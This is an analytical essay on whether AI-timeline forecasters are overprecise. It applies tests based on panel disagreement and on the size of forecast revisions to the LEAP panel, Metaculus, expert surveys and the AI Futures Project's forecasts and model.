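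Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, derive this relationship for economic forecasts. They focus on a different consequence, that pooling calibrated forecasts produces a distribution that is too wide. In one version of their main example, two forecasters predict the sum of three independent parts, each with a variance of 1. One sees the first part, the other sees the second, and neither sees the third. Each gives the correct distribution for what she knows, with a variance of 2. On average, their disagreement is 0.5 and the squared error of their mean forecast is 1.5, which is the stated variance minus the disagreement. The variance of the pooled distribution is 2.5 on average.

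The example also shows why the test needs more than one question. Even for these two ideal forecasters, disagreement exceeds their stated variance about 5% of the time by chance. Knüppel and Krüger show that this disagreement is also unrelated to the error of their average forecast, so when two experts are far apart on one question, we can't infer that the truth is unusually far from their average.

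For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of probability p has a stated variance of p(1 − p). Suppose half a panel gives an event a 10% chance and the other half gives it 90%. The disagreement is 0.16 and the stated variance is only 0.09, so the panel fails the test. Its average squared error will be 0.41 whether or not the event happens. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, one cluster of respondents put the chance of full automation of labor by 2080 near zero and another put it near one. Together, the two clusters fail by an even wider margin.

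### LEAP at the limit

Murphy and colleagues analyzed the first three surveys of the LEAP panel, which has 339 experts. On the questions where experts could state a range, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%.

At face value, that is just over the limit, so even if the panel's average forecasts were perfect, its members' standard deviations would be too small by a factor of 1.02. The factor rises to 1.14 if the average forecast typically misses by half of a member's stated standard deviation, and to 1.43 if it misses by a whole one. In the 2022 tournament, the four surprising AI results were about 0.9 standard deviations from the centre of the domain experts' forecasts. If LEAP's average forecasts are as far off, its members' distributions are too narrow by a factor of nearly 1.4, which is at the low end of the range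 of factors for professional economists forecasting more than a year ahead.

The members of the public the institute surveyed did worse. Their own uncertainty made up only 37% of the variation in their forecasts, so their standard deviations were too small by a factor of at least 1.3, however accurate their average forecast was.

The conclusion about the experts depends on how the variances were calculated, and there are several reasons to doubt that 51% can be distinguished from a figure well below half.

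#### Tails and outliers

LEAP forecasters give quartiles, but calculating a variance requires a whole distribution. Murphy and colleagues fitted a beta curve to each person's quartiles if the quantity had both a minimum and a maximum, as a percentage does, and a gamma curve if it had only one. They warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails. This matters because variance depends on squared distances from the mean, and half of each person's probability lies below the lower quartile or above the upper one.

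A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-like curve with thick tails, has 2.3 times the variance of an ordinary bell curve with the same quartiles. If the fitted curves understated everyone's variance by that much, the true share of disagreement would be 31%. An error that large is unlikely for a percentage, which can't go above 100, but even understating the variance by a quarter would lower the share to 45%.

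A few unusual panelists could also produce much of the disagreement. If ten of the 339 experts (3%) had estimates five stated standard deviations from everyone else's, they alone would create disagreement equal to about 70% of the average stated variance, which would bring the panel close to failing.

Using only the percentiles people stated avoids both problems. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, a range of 21 points. The median 25th percentile was 9% and the median 75th percentile was 28%, a range of 19 points. If both ranges came from bell curves, disagreement would account for 55% of the variation, compared with 47% in the published split. This check is rough, since Murphy and colleagues caution that 9% to 28% is not necessarily a typical person's interval. But it shows that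 thin fitted tails and a few outliers can't be the whole explanation.

#### Averages and scales

The 51% must be some average of each question's share, since a variance in dollars can't be added to a variance in percentage points. For work hours, disagreement made up 35% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 47% for 2030. For the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide, disagreement made up 47% for both 2027 and 2030. For the share of new drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, it made up 59% for 2027 and 2030 and 52% for 2040. So the panel is at the limit because the 51% averages questions where it passes with questions where it fails.

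Taking logarithms before calculating the variances could also change the shares, because a few high estimates dominate the variance of a quantity with a long upper tail. For example, the experts' pooled median for drug sales in 2027 was only 2.5%, while the quartiles were 1.1% and 6.8%. Calibrated forecasters should pass the test on any scale, so a clear failure on one scale would count against them even if they passed on another.

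The test doesn't have to use variance. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that uncertainty splits the same way under a family of scoring rules that includes the CRPS and the Brier score. Whatever the outcome, the members' average score is worse than the pooled forecast's by exactly the amount of their disagreement. Scores in this family are never below zero, so a calibrated group's disagreement can't exceed its average stated uncertainty under any of them. The CRPS suits LEAP because distant outcomes affect it much less than they affect variance. The limit on disagreement's share would be lower with the CRPS, though, at about 29% if everyone's distributions are bell curves of equal width.

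### Forecasts of AI's economic effects

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for outcomes such as annual GDP growth. They also gave forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and estimated how likely that scenario was.

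The study separates variation between people from variation between scenarios for AI progress. Among all the experts, differences between people accounted for an average of 14% of the variation in forecasts of five outcomes for 2030, and 32% for 2050. Both figures are well within the limit. If the experts are calibrated, their average forecast of GDP growth in 2030 should typically miss by about 1.2 percentage points.

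Splitting by scenario complicates the comparison with LEAP. In the researchers' illustrative example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Their method attributes 14% of the total variation to differences between the two people. The simpler split used for LEAP would attribute 11% to them, because some of their differences within scenarios cancel out in their overall forecasts.

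The exception was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. For 2050, differences between people made up 52% of the variation among all experts, and 62% among the AI company employees and policy researchers. Most of these differences came from different expectations about participation if AI progress is slow or moderate, and almost none came from different views of how likely rapid progress is. So a panel that fails the test on a question about AI's effects may be overprecise about something other than AI.

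That 62% is weaker evidence than it looks. The group had only about fifty people, and the calculation left out 24% of their forecasts for this question. The simple split would also put disagreement below half if people's differences from the group average in one scenario were unrelated to their differences in the other. But these seem likely to be related, since someone who expects many people to stop working for reasons unconnected with AI should expect it in both scenarios.

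In February 2026 the LEAP panel answered a shortened version of the same survey, so its members' answers to the two versions can be compared. The table shows what share of the variation comes from disagreement, according to the published calculations and to the rough check, which uses only the stated percentiles.

| Forecast | Group | Published share | Rough share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | LEAP experts | 47% | 55% |
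| Driverless ride-hailing trips, 2030 | LEAP experts | 47% | 55% |
| Driverless ride-hailing trips, 2030 | LEAP superforecasters | 48% | 65% |
| Driverless ride-hailing trips, 2030 | LEAP public | 66% | 72% |
| Sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | LEAP experts | 52% | 60% |
| GDP growth, 2030 | LEAP experts | – | 13% |
| GDP growth, 2030 | Karger and colleagues' experts | 16% | 27% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | LEAP experts | – | 46% |
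| GDP growth, 2050 | Karger and colleagues' experts | 27% | 54% |

The LEAP experts easily pass the test on GDP growth in 2030. Anyone can look up how much growth has varied over the past few decades, which gives forecasters a shared central estimate and a sensible width for their ranges. There is no such history for AI's share of drug sales. For growth in 2050, the experts come much closer to the limit, because their forecasts depend more on their beliefs about AI and less on the historical record.

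The question format doesn't seem to explain the difference. Forecasters gave quartiles for LEAP's technology questions and 10th and 90th percentiles for the growth questions. If people give much the same range whichever percentiles they are asked for, asking for the 10th and 90th makes them look more certain, which should have raised disagreement's share of the growth forecasts.

The rough share is higher than the published one in every row that has both. One reason may be that a few people with very wide distributions raise the average variance. If nine members of a panel state a standard deviation of 1 and the tenth states 10, their average variance is 10.9, so the nine could have central estimates about three of their own standard deviations apart and the panel would still pass. A group can therefore pass the test even if most of its members are badly overprecise. For Karger and colleagues'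 experts, the gap may also come from the forecasts the calculation left out. Depending on the question, these were 6% to 16% of the economists' forecasts and 10% to 30% of the other experts'.

### Other reasons to disagree

The test assumes that everyone is forecasting the same x, but people may disagree because they have read the question differently. If one panelist counts a drug as AI-discovered whenever its developers used AI heavily, and another counts it only if nobody could have found it without AI, their estimates can be far apart even though each is calibrated on the question as they read it. LEAP's definition requires that the process would probably not have happened without AI capabilities that appeared after 2022, which leaves room for both readings. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in school classrooms because panelists had interpreted it in opposite ways,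 although the institute had checked the wording extensively.

If differing interpretations produced only a fifth of the experts' disagreement, LEAP would be back within the limit, with about 41 parts of remaining disagreement to 49 of stated uncertainty. The panel could then be calibrated if its average forecast typically missed by about 40% of a member's stated standard deviation.

This defence works only if the forecaster had no reason to notice the ambiguity. If she sees that a question is ambiguous, she should allow for the chance that the organisers will resolve it differently from her own reading. A reader who plans around her interval will be just as surprised if they do.

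Private information can explain why forecasters disagree, but it doesn't remove the limit on how much they should. The limit holds even in Knüppel and Krüger's example, where each forecaster sees something the other doesn't. If Marta knows about an unreleased model and Joel doesn't, Joel's distribution should be wide enough to reflect his ignorance. On average over many such cases, her information can move her estimate far from his only if he was uncertain enough to allow for news of that size.

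LEAP's data also suggest that private information is not the main source of the disagreement. Several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information. If insiders' knowledge mattered much, people in the AI industry should as a group forecast differently from computer scientists, economists and policy experts. Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups in pairs on every forecast with a clear connection to AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. The experts' written reasons also suggest that they disagree about how to interpret the same public record. One thought the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no grounds for expecting rapid progress in the next five, while another thought the last three years had been immense and the next five could bring highly autonomous systems.

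### Who is overprecise?

Even a clear failure shows only that a group's members are overprecise on average. Suppose three people expect human-level AI in 2028, 2035 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of one year. The variance of their three predictions is 84 times the variance each of them states, so at least two of them must be badly wrong. The third may have the expertise to justify her precision, but nothing in the forecasts identifies her. All three are equally narrow, and in a field that has repeatedly underestimated AI, the person furthest from the average may be the one who is right.

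Forecasters can agree and still be poorly calibrated. A shared mistake, such as the experts' underestimate of Covid-19 deaths, doesn't make people disagree more, so a panel whose members all make the same mistake will pass a test based on disagreement, however narrow their intervals are.

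## What revisions reveal about earlier certainty

A mistake that a whole panel shares comes to light later, when evidence arrives and the members all revise their forecasts in the same direction. People revise their AI timelines every few months, so an observer can start checking them long before human-level AI arrives, by comparing how far a forecaster's estimate has moved with how uncertain she said she was at the start.

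### Why revisions should average zero

Suppose Marta gives a 30% chance that AI will pass some milestone by 2032, and she is sure that next summer she will say 40%. Then she already has a reason to say 40%, and she should say it today. A coherent forecaster, one who updates her beliefs as the rules of probability require, gives a forecast today that equals the average of the forecasts she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She can still expect to change her mind, as long as the increases and decreases she expects average out to zero.

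A forecaster may still know which direction her next revision is more likely to take. If human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year until it does, the expected date is 20 years away. If the first year passes without it, which happens 95% of the time, the expected date moves one year later. In the other 5% of cases, AI has arrived 19 years earlier than expected. The average revision is zero, since 0.95 × 1 equals 0.05 × 19. A forecaster whose expected date moves a year later every year may therefore be coherent, even if this sounds like an excuse.

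This reasoning applies to probabilities and mean dates, but it doesn't strictly apply to medians, which most forecasters publish. It is therefore safer to ask how the probability of arrival by a fixed date has changed.

### How far a coherent forecaster moves

A probability that starts at p ends at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. The total change is therefore 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p. Its expected square is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The total change is also the sum of all the revisions along the way. Each revision averages zero whatever came before it, so the cross terms vanish on average, and

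expected sum of squared revisions = p(1 − p)

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this equality into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. In their simplest example, a person watches two fair coin tosses and forecasts the chance that both land heads, starting at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0%, and her squared revisions add up to 0.0625. If it lands heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and her squared revisions add up to 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The average of the two cases is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

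An observer can use the test before the event resolves. Between any two dates, the expected movement equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). Someone who starts at 50%, swings about and ends at 50% has moved without becoming any surer, which a coherent forecaster should seldom do.

For an arrival date, the expected sum of squared revisions to the mean equals the variance the forecaster stated at the start minus the variance she still expects to have at the end. Without a stated variance, no series of dates is suspicious, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of revisions could be normal for a coherent person if the possible outcomes are extreme enough. Revisions therefore can't be used to test a forecaster who publishes only a median.

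A forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance should later raise her forecast to 50% at most one time in ten. When she does reach 50%, the event should happen half the time. If she reached 50% more than one time in ten, the event would therefore happen more than 5% of the time, which contradicts her first forecast.

Now suppose her forecast of the arrival date has a standard deviation of two years, and so a variance of 4. The squared change in her mean can't average more than 4, and a shift of six years has a square of 36, so the chance of one is at most one in nine. It is that high only in the unusual case where her mean either moves by exactly six years or doesn't change. If her beliefs follow a bell curve, the chance of a shift of six years or more is about 1 in 370 even if she learns the exact date. If the news removes only half of her variance, the chance is about 1 in 45,000.

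The sum of squared revisions can miss a large change made in small steps. If she moves her forecast six years in twelve steps of half a year, the squares add up to only 3, which is within her allowance. The observer should therefore also square the net change, which gives 36 here. For a coherent forecaster, the two figures are equal on average. A squared net change far above the sum suggests that she reacted too slowly and had to keep moving the same way, while one far below it suggests that she overreacted and had to move back.

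The same revision can count heavily against one forecaster and hardly at all against another. Suppose Marta and Joel both move their medians for human-level AI from the end of 2036 to the end of 2032. Marta's original quartiles implied about a 6% chance of arrival by the end of 2032, so she should end up with a median that early at most 12% of the time. Joel's implied a 31% chance, so he should end up with one at most 62% of the time.

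### A test on real forecasters

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The data come from the tournament in which Moore and Swift found confidence only about 3% too high. On average, people's forecasts moved 20% more than their stated uncertainty allowed, and those who revised more than others on one event tended to do so on other events. Prices in a sports prediction market moved by close to the amount their uncertainty allowed, once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. A computer program's forecasts of baseball games moved slightly too little.

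Excess movement means that forecasts tended to drift back towards 50%, so they had been too extreme. If the excess came from the original widths, a 20% excess means the standard deviations were about 10% too small, a much smaller error than economists make when forecasting more than a year ahead. But the excess might also come from overreaction to news, in which case the later forecasts would be the faulty ones.

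Careless reporting also adds movement, because a random error pushes the forecast away from the person's true belief and the next answer brings it back. Augenblick and Rabin doubt that this explains the 20%. In their simulation, a person whose true belief was 50% would have had to report figures scattered across almost 50 percentage points to produce it.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who follows AI closely gets weak evidence every week and strong evidence once or twice a year, so she may revise her forecasts too much in response to the weak evidence and too little in response to the strong. The two errors can cancel out when her revisions are added up.

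The test can't identify a stubborn forecaster from one history. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. If he never makes one, a coherent observer's forecast rises to 100% in tiny steps, with almost no movement in total. The test also can't identify someone who ignores the news, because her forecasts look like those of a person who never received it. If Marta is badly overprecise and never revises, the test won't detect it.

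### Timelines that moved a long way

In the best-known revision, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years, according to Forethought. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews several groups of forecasters and finds that all of them shortened their estimates in recent years.

The crowd can be treated as one forecaster whose median was 2070 in 2020 and 2030 by early 2025. Whether this 45-year fall in her median wait is damning or fairly ordinary depends on the probability she gave in 2020 to arrival within ten years. If her distribution was lognormal with a width ratio of 2.25, that probability was 0.4%, and her median should have fallen this far less than 1% of the time. With a ratio of 4, the probability was 6% and the chance of such a fall was at most 12%. With a ratio of 9, the figures are 16% and 32%.

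Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) publishes quartiles alongside the median, so the width of the crowd's forecast before a revision is known if somebody saved the quartiles at the time. In early 2025 the quartiles were October 2026 and April 2038, the later date being nearly 8 times as far away as the earlier one. If the forecast was equally wide in 2020, the limit on its long shift since then is about 30%.

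By late October 2025, the Metaculus median had moved from April 2030 to June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045. In late 2026 it was April 2030 again. The crowd's probability of arrival by April 2030 had gone from 50% to about 35% and back to 50%. The squares of these two revisions add up to about 0.045, yet the crowd was as uncertain about that date as before. Revisions that don't reduce uncertainty fit the pattern of overreaction, but 0.045 is small compared with 0.25, the average total for a calibrated 50% forecast by the time it resolves.

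In Grace and colleagues' Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the pooled date for even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. Forethought points out that the pooled 80% intervals in these surveys run from years to centuries. If the 2022 curve had the same proportions as the 2023 one, it already implied about a 37% chance of arrival by 2047.

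The table treats these revisions and several from the AI Futures Project the same way. The last column divides the earlier probability by the later one, which gives the highest possible probability that a coherent forecaster who started at the first would ever reach the second. Figures marked "about" rely on interpolation.

| Forecaster and period | Event | Earlier probability | Later probability | Happens at most |
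|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early 2025 to October 2025 | General AI later than June 2033 | about 37% | 50% | 74% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 to late 2026 | General AI by April 2030 | about 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Expert Survey, 2022 to 2023 | High-level machine intelligence by 2047 | about 37% | 50% | 74% |
| Kokotajlo, 2018 to early 2026 | Human-level AI by 2040 | 30% | at least 76% | 39% |
| Lifland, 2021 to January 2026 | Transformative AI or AGI by 2036 | just over 10% | just over 50% | about 20% |
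| Kokotajlo, early 2026 to November 2026 | TED-AI before 2028 | about 19% | 35–65% | 29–54% |
| Kokotajlo's model, August to November 2026 | AI speeds up progress at least 1.7 times by November | under 4% | about 50% | 8% |

Only the last row is as surprising as the rise from 5% to 50%. The others are large revisions by people who had said they were very unsure, so they don't show that those people had been overconfident.

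#### Two opposite patterns

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo have left the fullest public record of any timeline forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs it from old posts and survey answers. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. The squares of those five revisions add up to 263, while the square of the net change, 29 years, is 841. This looks more like someone who took in the news too slowly, though a coherent forecaster can also produce such a run, much as five coin tosses come out alike one time in sixteen. Lifland says that in 2021 he was discounting short timelines because the people drawn to AI safety tend to hold them.

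By contrast, Kokotajlo's recent forecasts moved later and then earlier again. His median for AGI was 2027 until January 2025, 2028 that spring, the end of 2029 by August and December 2030 by January 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his date for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, and by November it was close to 2028. His squared revisions add up to about 8 years squared, although he ended within about a year of where he had started.

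Someone who had claimed a standard deviation of one year would have used up eight times her allowance in under two years. Kokotajlo's stated uncertainty was much wider. In early 2026 he put a 10% chance on arrival within a year and another 10% on arrival more than 25 years away, which implies a variance of at least 29 whatever the shape of the curve between those points. He had also published a full distribution in February 2024, so anyone who wants a more exact calculation can use his starting width.

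Not all of this movement came from news about AI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a rebuilt model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of what an Automated Coder must do with 80% success, from tasks that take a human expert three years to tasks that take one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

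Revisions like these count against a forecaster's earlier certainty whether they come from a rebuilt model or a new benchmark score, because her distribution should already have included the chance that her model was wrong. Lifland had partly allowed for this. In April 2025 his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, more than a year later than his model's, because he suspected the model had faults he hadn't found.

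### The same people asked twice

The LEAP panel provides the clearest of these histories because the institute asked the same people the same question twice. It asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rate on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of inventions. Credit cards rate 7, as a technology of the decade, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, and the institute has published both sets of answers.

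The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In 2026 the average expert put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10. For the overall average to be 8.06, the remaining 30% must average about 6.7, which gives the pooled distribution a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the 2025 distribution was about as wide, the experts as a group moved by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and the superforecasters by about a third, and neither shift is remarkable.

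Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages. Of the panelists who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than a whole level and 11% lowered it by more than that. The average squared revision was therefore at least 0.26, or about 0.8 if the revisions follow a bell curve. The pooled variance of 1.3 includes disagreement between panelists. If disagreement makes up half of it, as it did across LEAP's early questions, a typical panelist's own variance is about 0.65. She should then expect her squared revisions to add up to about 0.65 over the whole period to 2040. The average squared revision in nine months was at least 40% of that, and more than all of it if the revisions follow a bell curve.

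This calculation is rough, but it is the strongest sign in any of the four histories that individuals were too sure of their answers. Many panelists probably have no settled view of AI's impact in 2040 and work out a fresh answer each time. They probably weren't overreacting to news, because they all lived through the same nine months of AI progress. News on that scale ought to push most people the same way, yet almost as many panelists moved sharply down as sharply up. Readers of the survey see only the answer a panelist gave on one occasion, so they should treat her distribution as wider than she stated it, by enough to cover what she might have said in another month.

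### Surprise or overprecision?

One forecaster's history is a single sample, so it takes a lot of movement to show that the forecaster is incoherent. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's simplest rule rejects coherence at the 5% level only if the squared revisions sum to more than 5, twenty times the average for a coherent forecaster. A stricter proof lowers the threshold to about 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true figure is near 1.31. A forecaster would have to swing between 25% and 75% six times to exceed 1.31, and none of the AI timelines has moved nearly that much.

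The forecasters and the questions also changed. Metaculus's question had about 1,500 participants in early 2025 and about 1,900 in late 2026, so new participants may account for some of the change in the crowd's forecast. Each wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI drew its own sample of researchers. Kokotajlo's early forecasts concerned the automation of remote jobs, an intelligence explosion or simply "AGI", and the AI Futures Project later matched them to TED-AI. The project explains that in August 2026 it began to forecast on the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Some of its members had already assumed this and others had not, so a date could move earlier without any new evidence about AI.

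A large revision can also be the right response to a surprise. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI's own contribution had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had forecast a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Anyone who had held that view and believed the new estimate should have revised their forecast substantially.

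*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives this defence some outside support. It scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. If nearly everyone was surprised, the AI Futures Project wasn't unusually careless. A single 4% event is also unsurprising for a group that forecasts dozens of quantities.

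The defence is weaker because the group had just become more certain. In the August update, Lifland and colleagues said they felt "somewhat more confident", partly because three ways of extrapolating to an Automated Coder gave similar dates. Kokotajlo narrowed his distribution slightly because of that agreement. But he had chosen the parameters for all three methods himself, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would have been. The group acknowledged that it might have chosen parameters that confirmed its existing views, though it had tried not to look at the results first. In August the group judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace of *AI 2027*, and in November it put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of that scenario.

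Two critics of the November revisions disagree about which forecasts were at fault. Mowshowitz thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. If so, the revision was predictable from public information, and the summer's forecasts put too much probability on later dates. Tadepalli thinks people are now moving too fast. He expects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI's help does, and he calls the updates "suspiciously asymmetric". If he is right, the November forecasts are overprecise, and the dates will move later again. A single jump is not enough evidence for the movement test to settle the disagreement, though a return to 2030 in the next few updates would support Tadepalli's view.

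### A design that could settle it

A better test would put the same questions to the same people every quarter, with fixed wording and conditions. Each panelist would give the probability that a milestone arrives by 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2040, so the test would need neither medians nor fitted curves. Quarterly forecasts would be frequent enough, because the equality between movement and lost uncertainty holds between any two dates. LEAP already has such a panel and repeats questions.

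The organisers would also need to measure noise. They could ask a random tenth of the panel the same questions again a week later, when little has changed, and subtract any movement from the quarterly total. This would show how much of the individual movement in the LEAP data was indecision.

The number of questions matters more than the number of people. Augenblick and Rabin suggest, based on simulations, using their main test only when the total movement across all forecasts is at least 3. A question that starts at 20% contributes 0.16 on average by the time it resolves, so about nineteen such questions would be enough if they were independent. Questions about AI aren't independent, so the organisers would want many more, and most would have to resolve within a few years.

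Adding people to a panel is useful mainly for finding out which members are too sure. Everyone on the panel sees roughly the same news, so a member who regularly revises her forecasts much further than her colleagues do on the same questions is probably either careless in her answers or too sure of each new one. In the geopolitical tournament this tendency carried over from one event to another, so an observer could identify it from a member's forecasts of next year's benchmarks and take it into account when reading her forecast for 2040.

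## Arguments for narrow and for broad timelines

It is too early to tell from the AI Futures Project's revisions whether its November forecasts were an overreaction or an overdue correction, but the reasoning can still be examined. People who give narrow timelines mostly rely on four claims: computing power and investment are growing at rates that cannot last, forecasters can extend measured trends, AI already speeds up AI research, and a near event is easier to date than a distant one. All four are at least partly true, but some of them are better arguments for an early forecast than for a narrow one.

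### The AI Futures model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the best-known model of this kind. It tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding at an AI company, so the software improves faster, which in turn speeds up the growth of effective compute. Once an Automated Coder has replaced the programmers, progress depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher when its research taste matches that of the best human researcher.

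The forecasters give each uncertain input a range of values, then run the model many times with different draws from those ranges. The resulting dates form the model's timeline distribution. Only some of the input values are based on data, and the forecasters call the rest intuitive guesses.

Much of the spread in forecast dates for the Automated Coder comes from one guess about whether each doubling of METR's time horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, counts 33 inputs in the model and warns that changing this one alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

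The timing of later milestones depends heavily on whether AI can keep accelerating its own improvement through better research taste alone, without more chips or better coding. In the median case it can't, because each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of runs, each doubling takes less time than the last. Five doublings take 7.4 times as long as the first in the median case, but only 2.8 times as long if each is 30% shorter than the one before, which is roughly what the group's older model assumed. The distribution for superintelligence therefore combines fast and slow scenarios.

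In December 2025 Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo both used their judgement to adjust the model's output. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened his distribution in both directions, giving about a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050.

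### Growth that cannot last

AI companies have been multiplying their computing power every year, but they can't keep doing so for decades because chip production and investment are limited. If human-level AI needs some unknown amount of computing power, companies are most likely to reach that amount in the years when their computing power grows fastest, so probability should be concentrated in the next few years.

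Figures in Kwa's note show how strong the bunching is. The note assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that yearly growth then slows from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. If the required amount of computing power is equally likely to fall anywhere along that path on a logarithmic scale, the four years from 2026 to 2029 get about 22% of the probability, although they are only an eighth of the period. A year before 2030 is nearly twice as likely as the average year, so the bunching is real but moderate.

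The slowdown in the growth of computing power also stretches the late end of the distribution. If AI falls short of the milestone by 2030, each further multiple of computing power will take longer to arrive. Unsustainable growth therefore produces a forecast with an early peak and a long tail. Lifland's adjusted forecast had that shape, with a 10th percentile in mid-2027 and a 90th in 2085. A narrow forecast also requires believing that the next few years of growth will supply enough computing power to reach the milestone, and the limits on growth are no reason to believe that.

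The limits also apply less directly to software, which accounts for most of the progress in the AI Futures Project's simulations. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. By a wall he means that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies find no new ways to spend resources usefully. They have found four so far, including larger training runs and letting models think for longer. These exceptions leave room for a broad forecast. Someone who gives a wall or a deliberate slowdown a 25% chance, and expects either to delay the milestone past 2036, has a 75th percentile of 2036 even if she accepts the rest of his claim.

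### Extending a measured trend

Forecasters extend METR's time horizon trend more often than any other. In spring 2026 the best horizon at 80% success was about 3 hours. To extrapolate from it, forecasters need a doubling time and the horizon at which an AI system counts as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo has asked whether that horizon is one month or 100 years. The table shows the resulting dates if the doubling time stays constant.

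| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 100 working years | September 2031 | September 2035 |

These dates span more than seven years, and each is calculated by assuming the trend continues unchanged. The doubling time has also changed. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

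A shrinking doubling time could mean that the trend is superexponential, with each doubling coming faster than the last, or it could be a temporary boost. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards a temporary boost, because companies had begun to spend far more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and would soon be unable to keep raising that spending so fast. He thought a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not. With his other inputs unchanged, switching from a superexponential to a plain exponential trend moved the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Using the faster recent doubling time with the plain exponential brought it back to 2030.

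#### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, an earlier version of the current model. Its main target was the superexponential curve. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, as that version assumed, and the next one takes six months. All future doublings together then take 6/(1 − 0.9), or 60 months, so the horizon reaches infinity in five years, whether it is an hour today or a thousandth of a second. The date depends almost entirely on the assumed 10%, and hardly on how capable AI is now. With 5% the wait is ten years, and with 2% it is twenty-five.

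titotal also found that a curve the group had publicised didn't match its own model. The complaint was not that the group had built a rough model, but that people were treating it as rigorous research.

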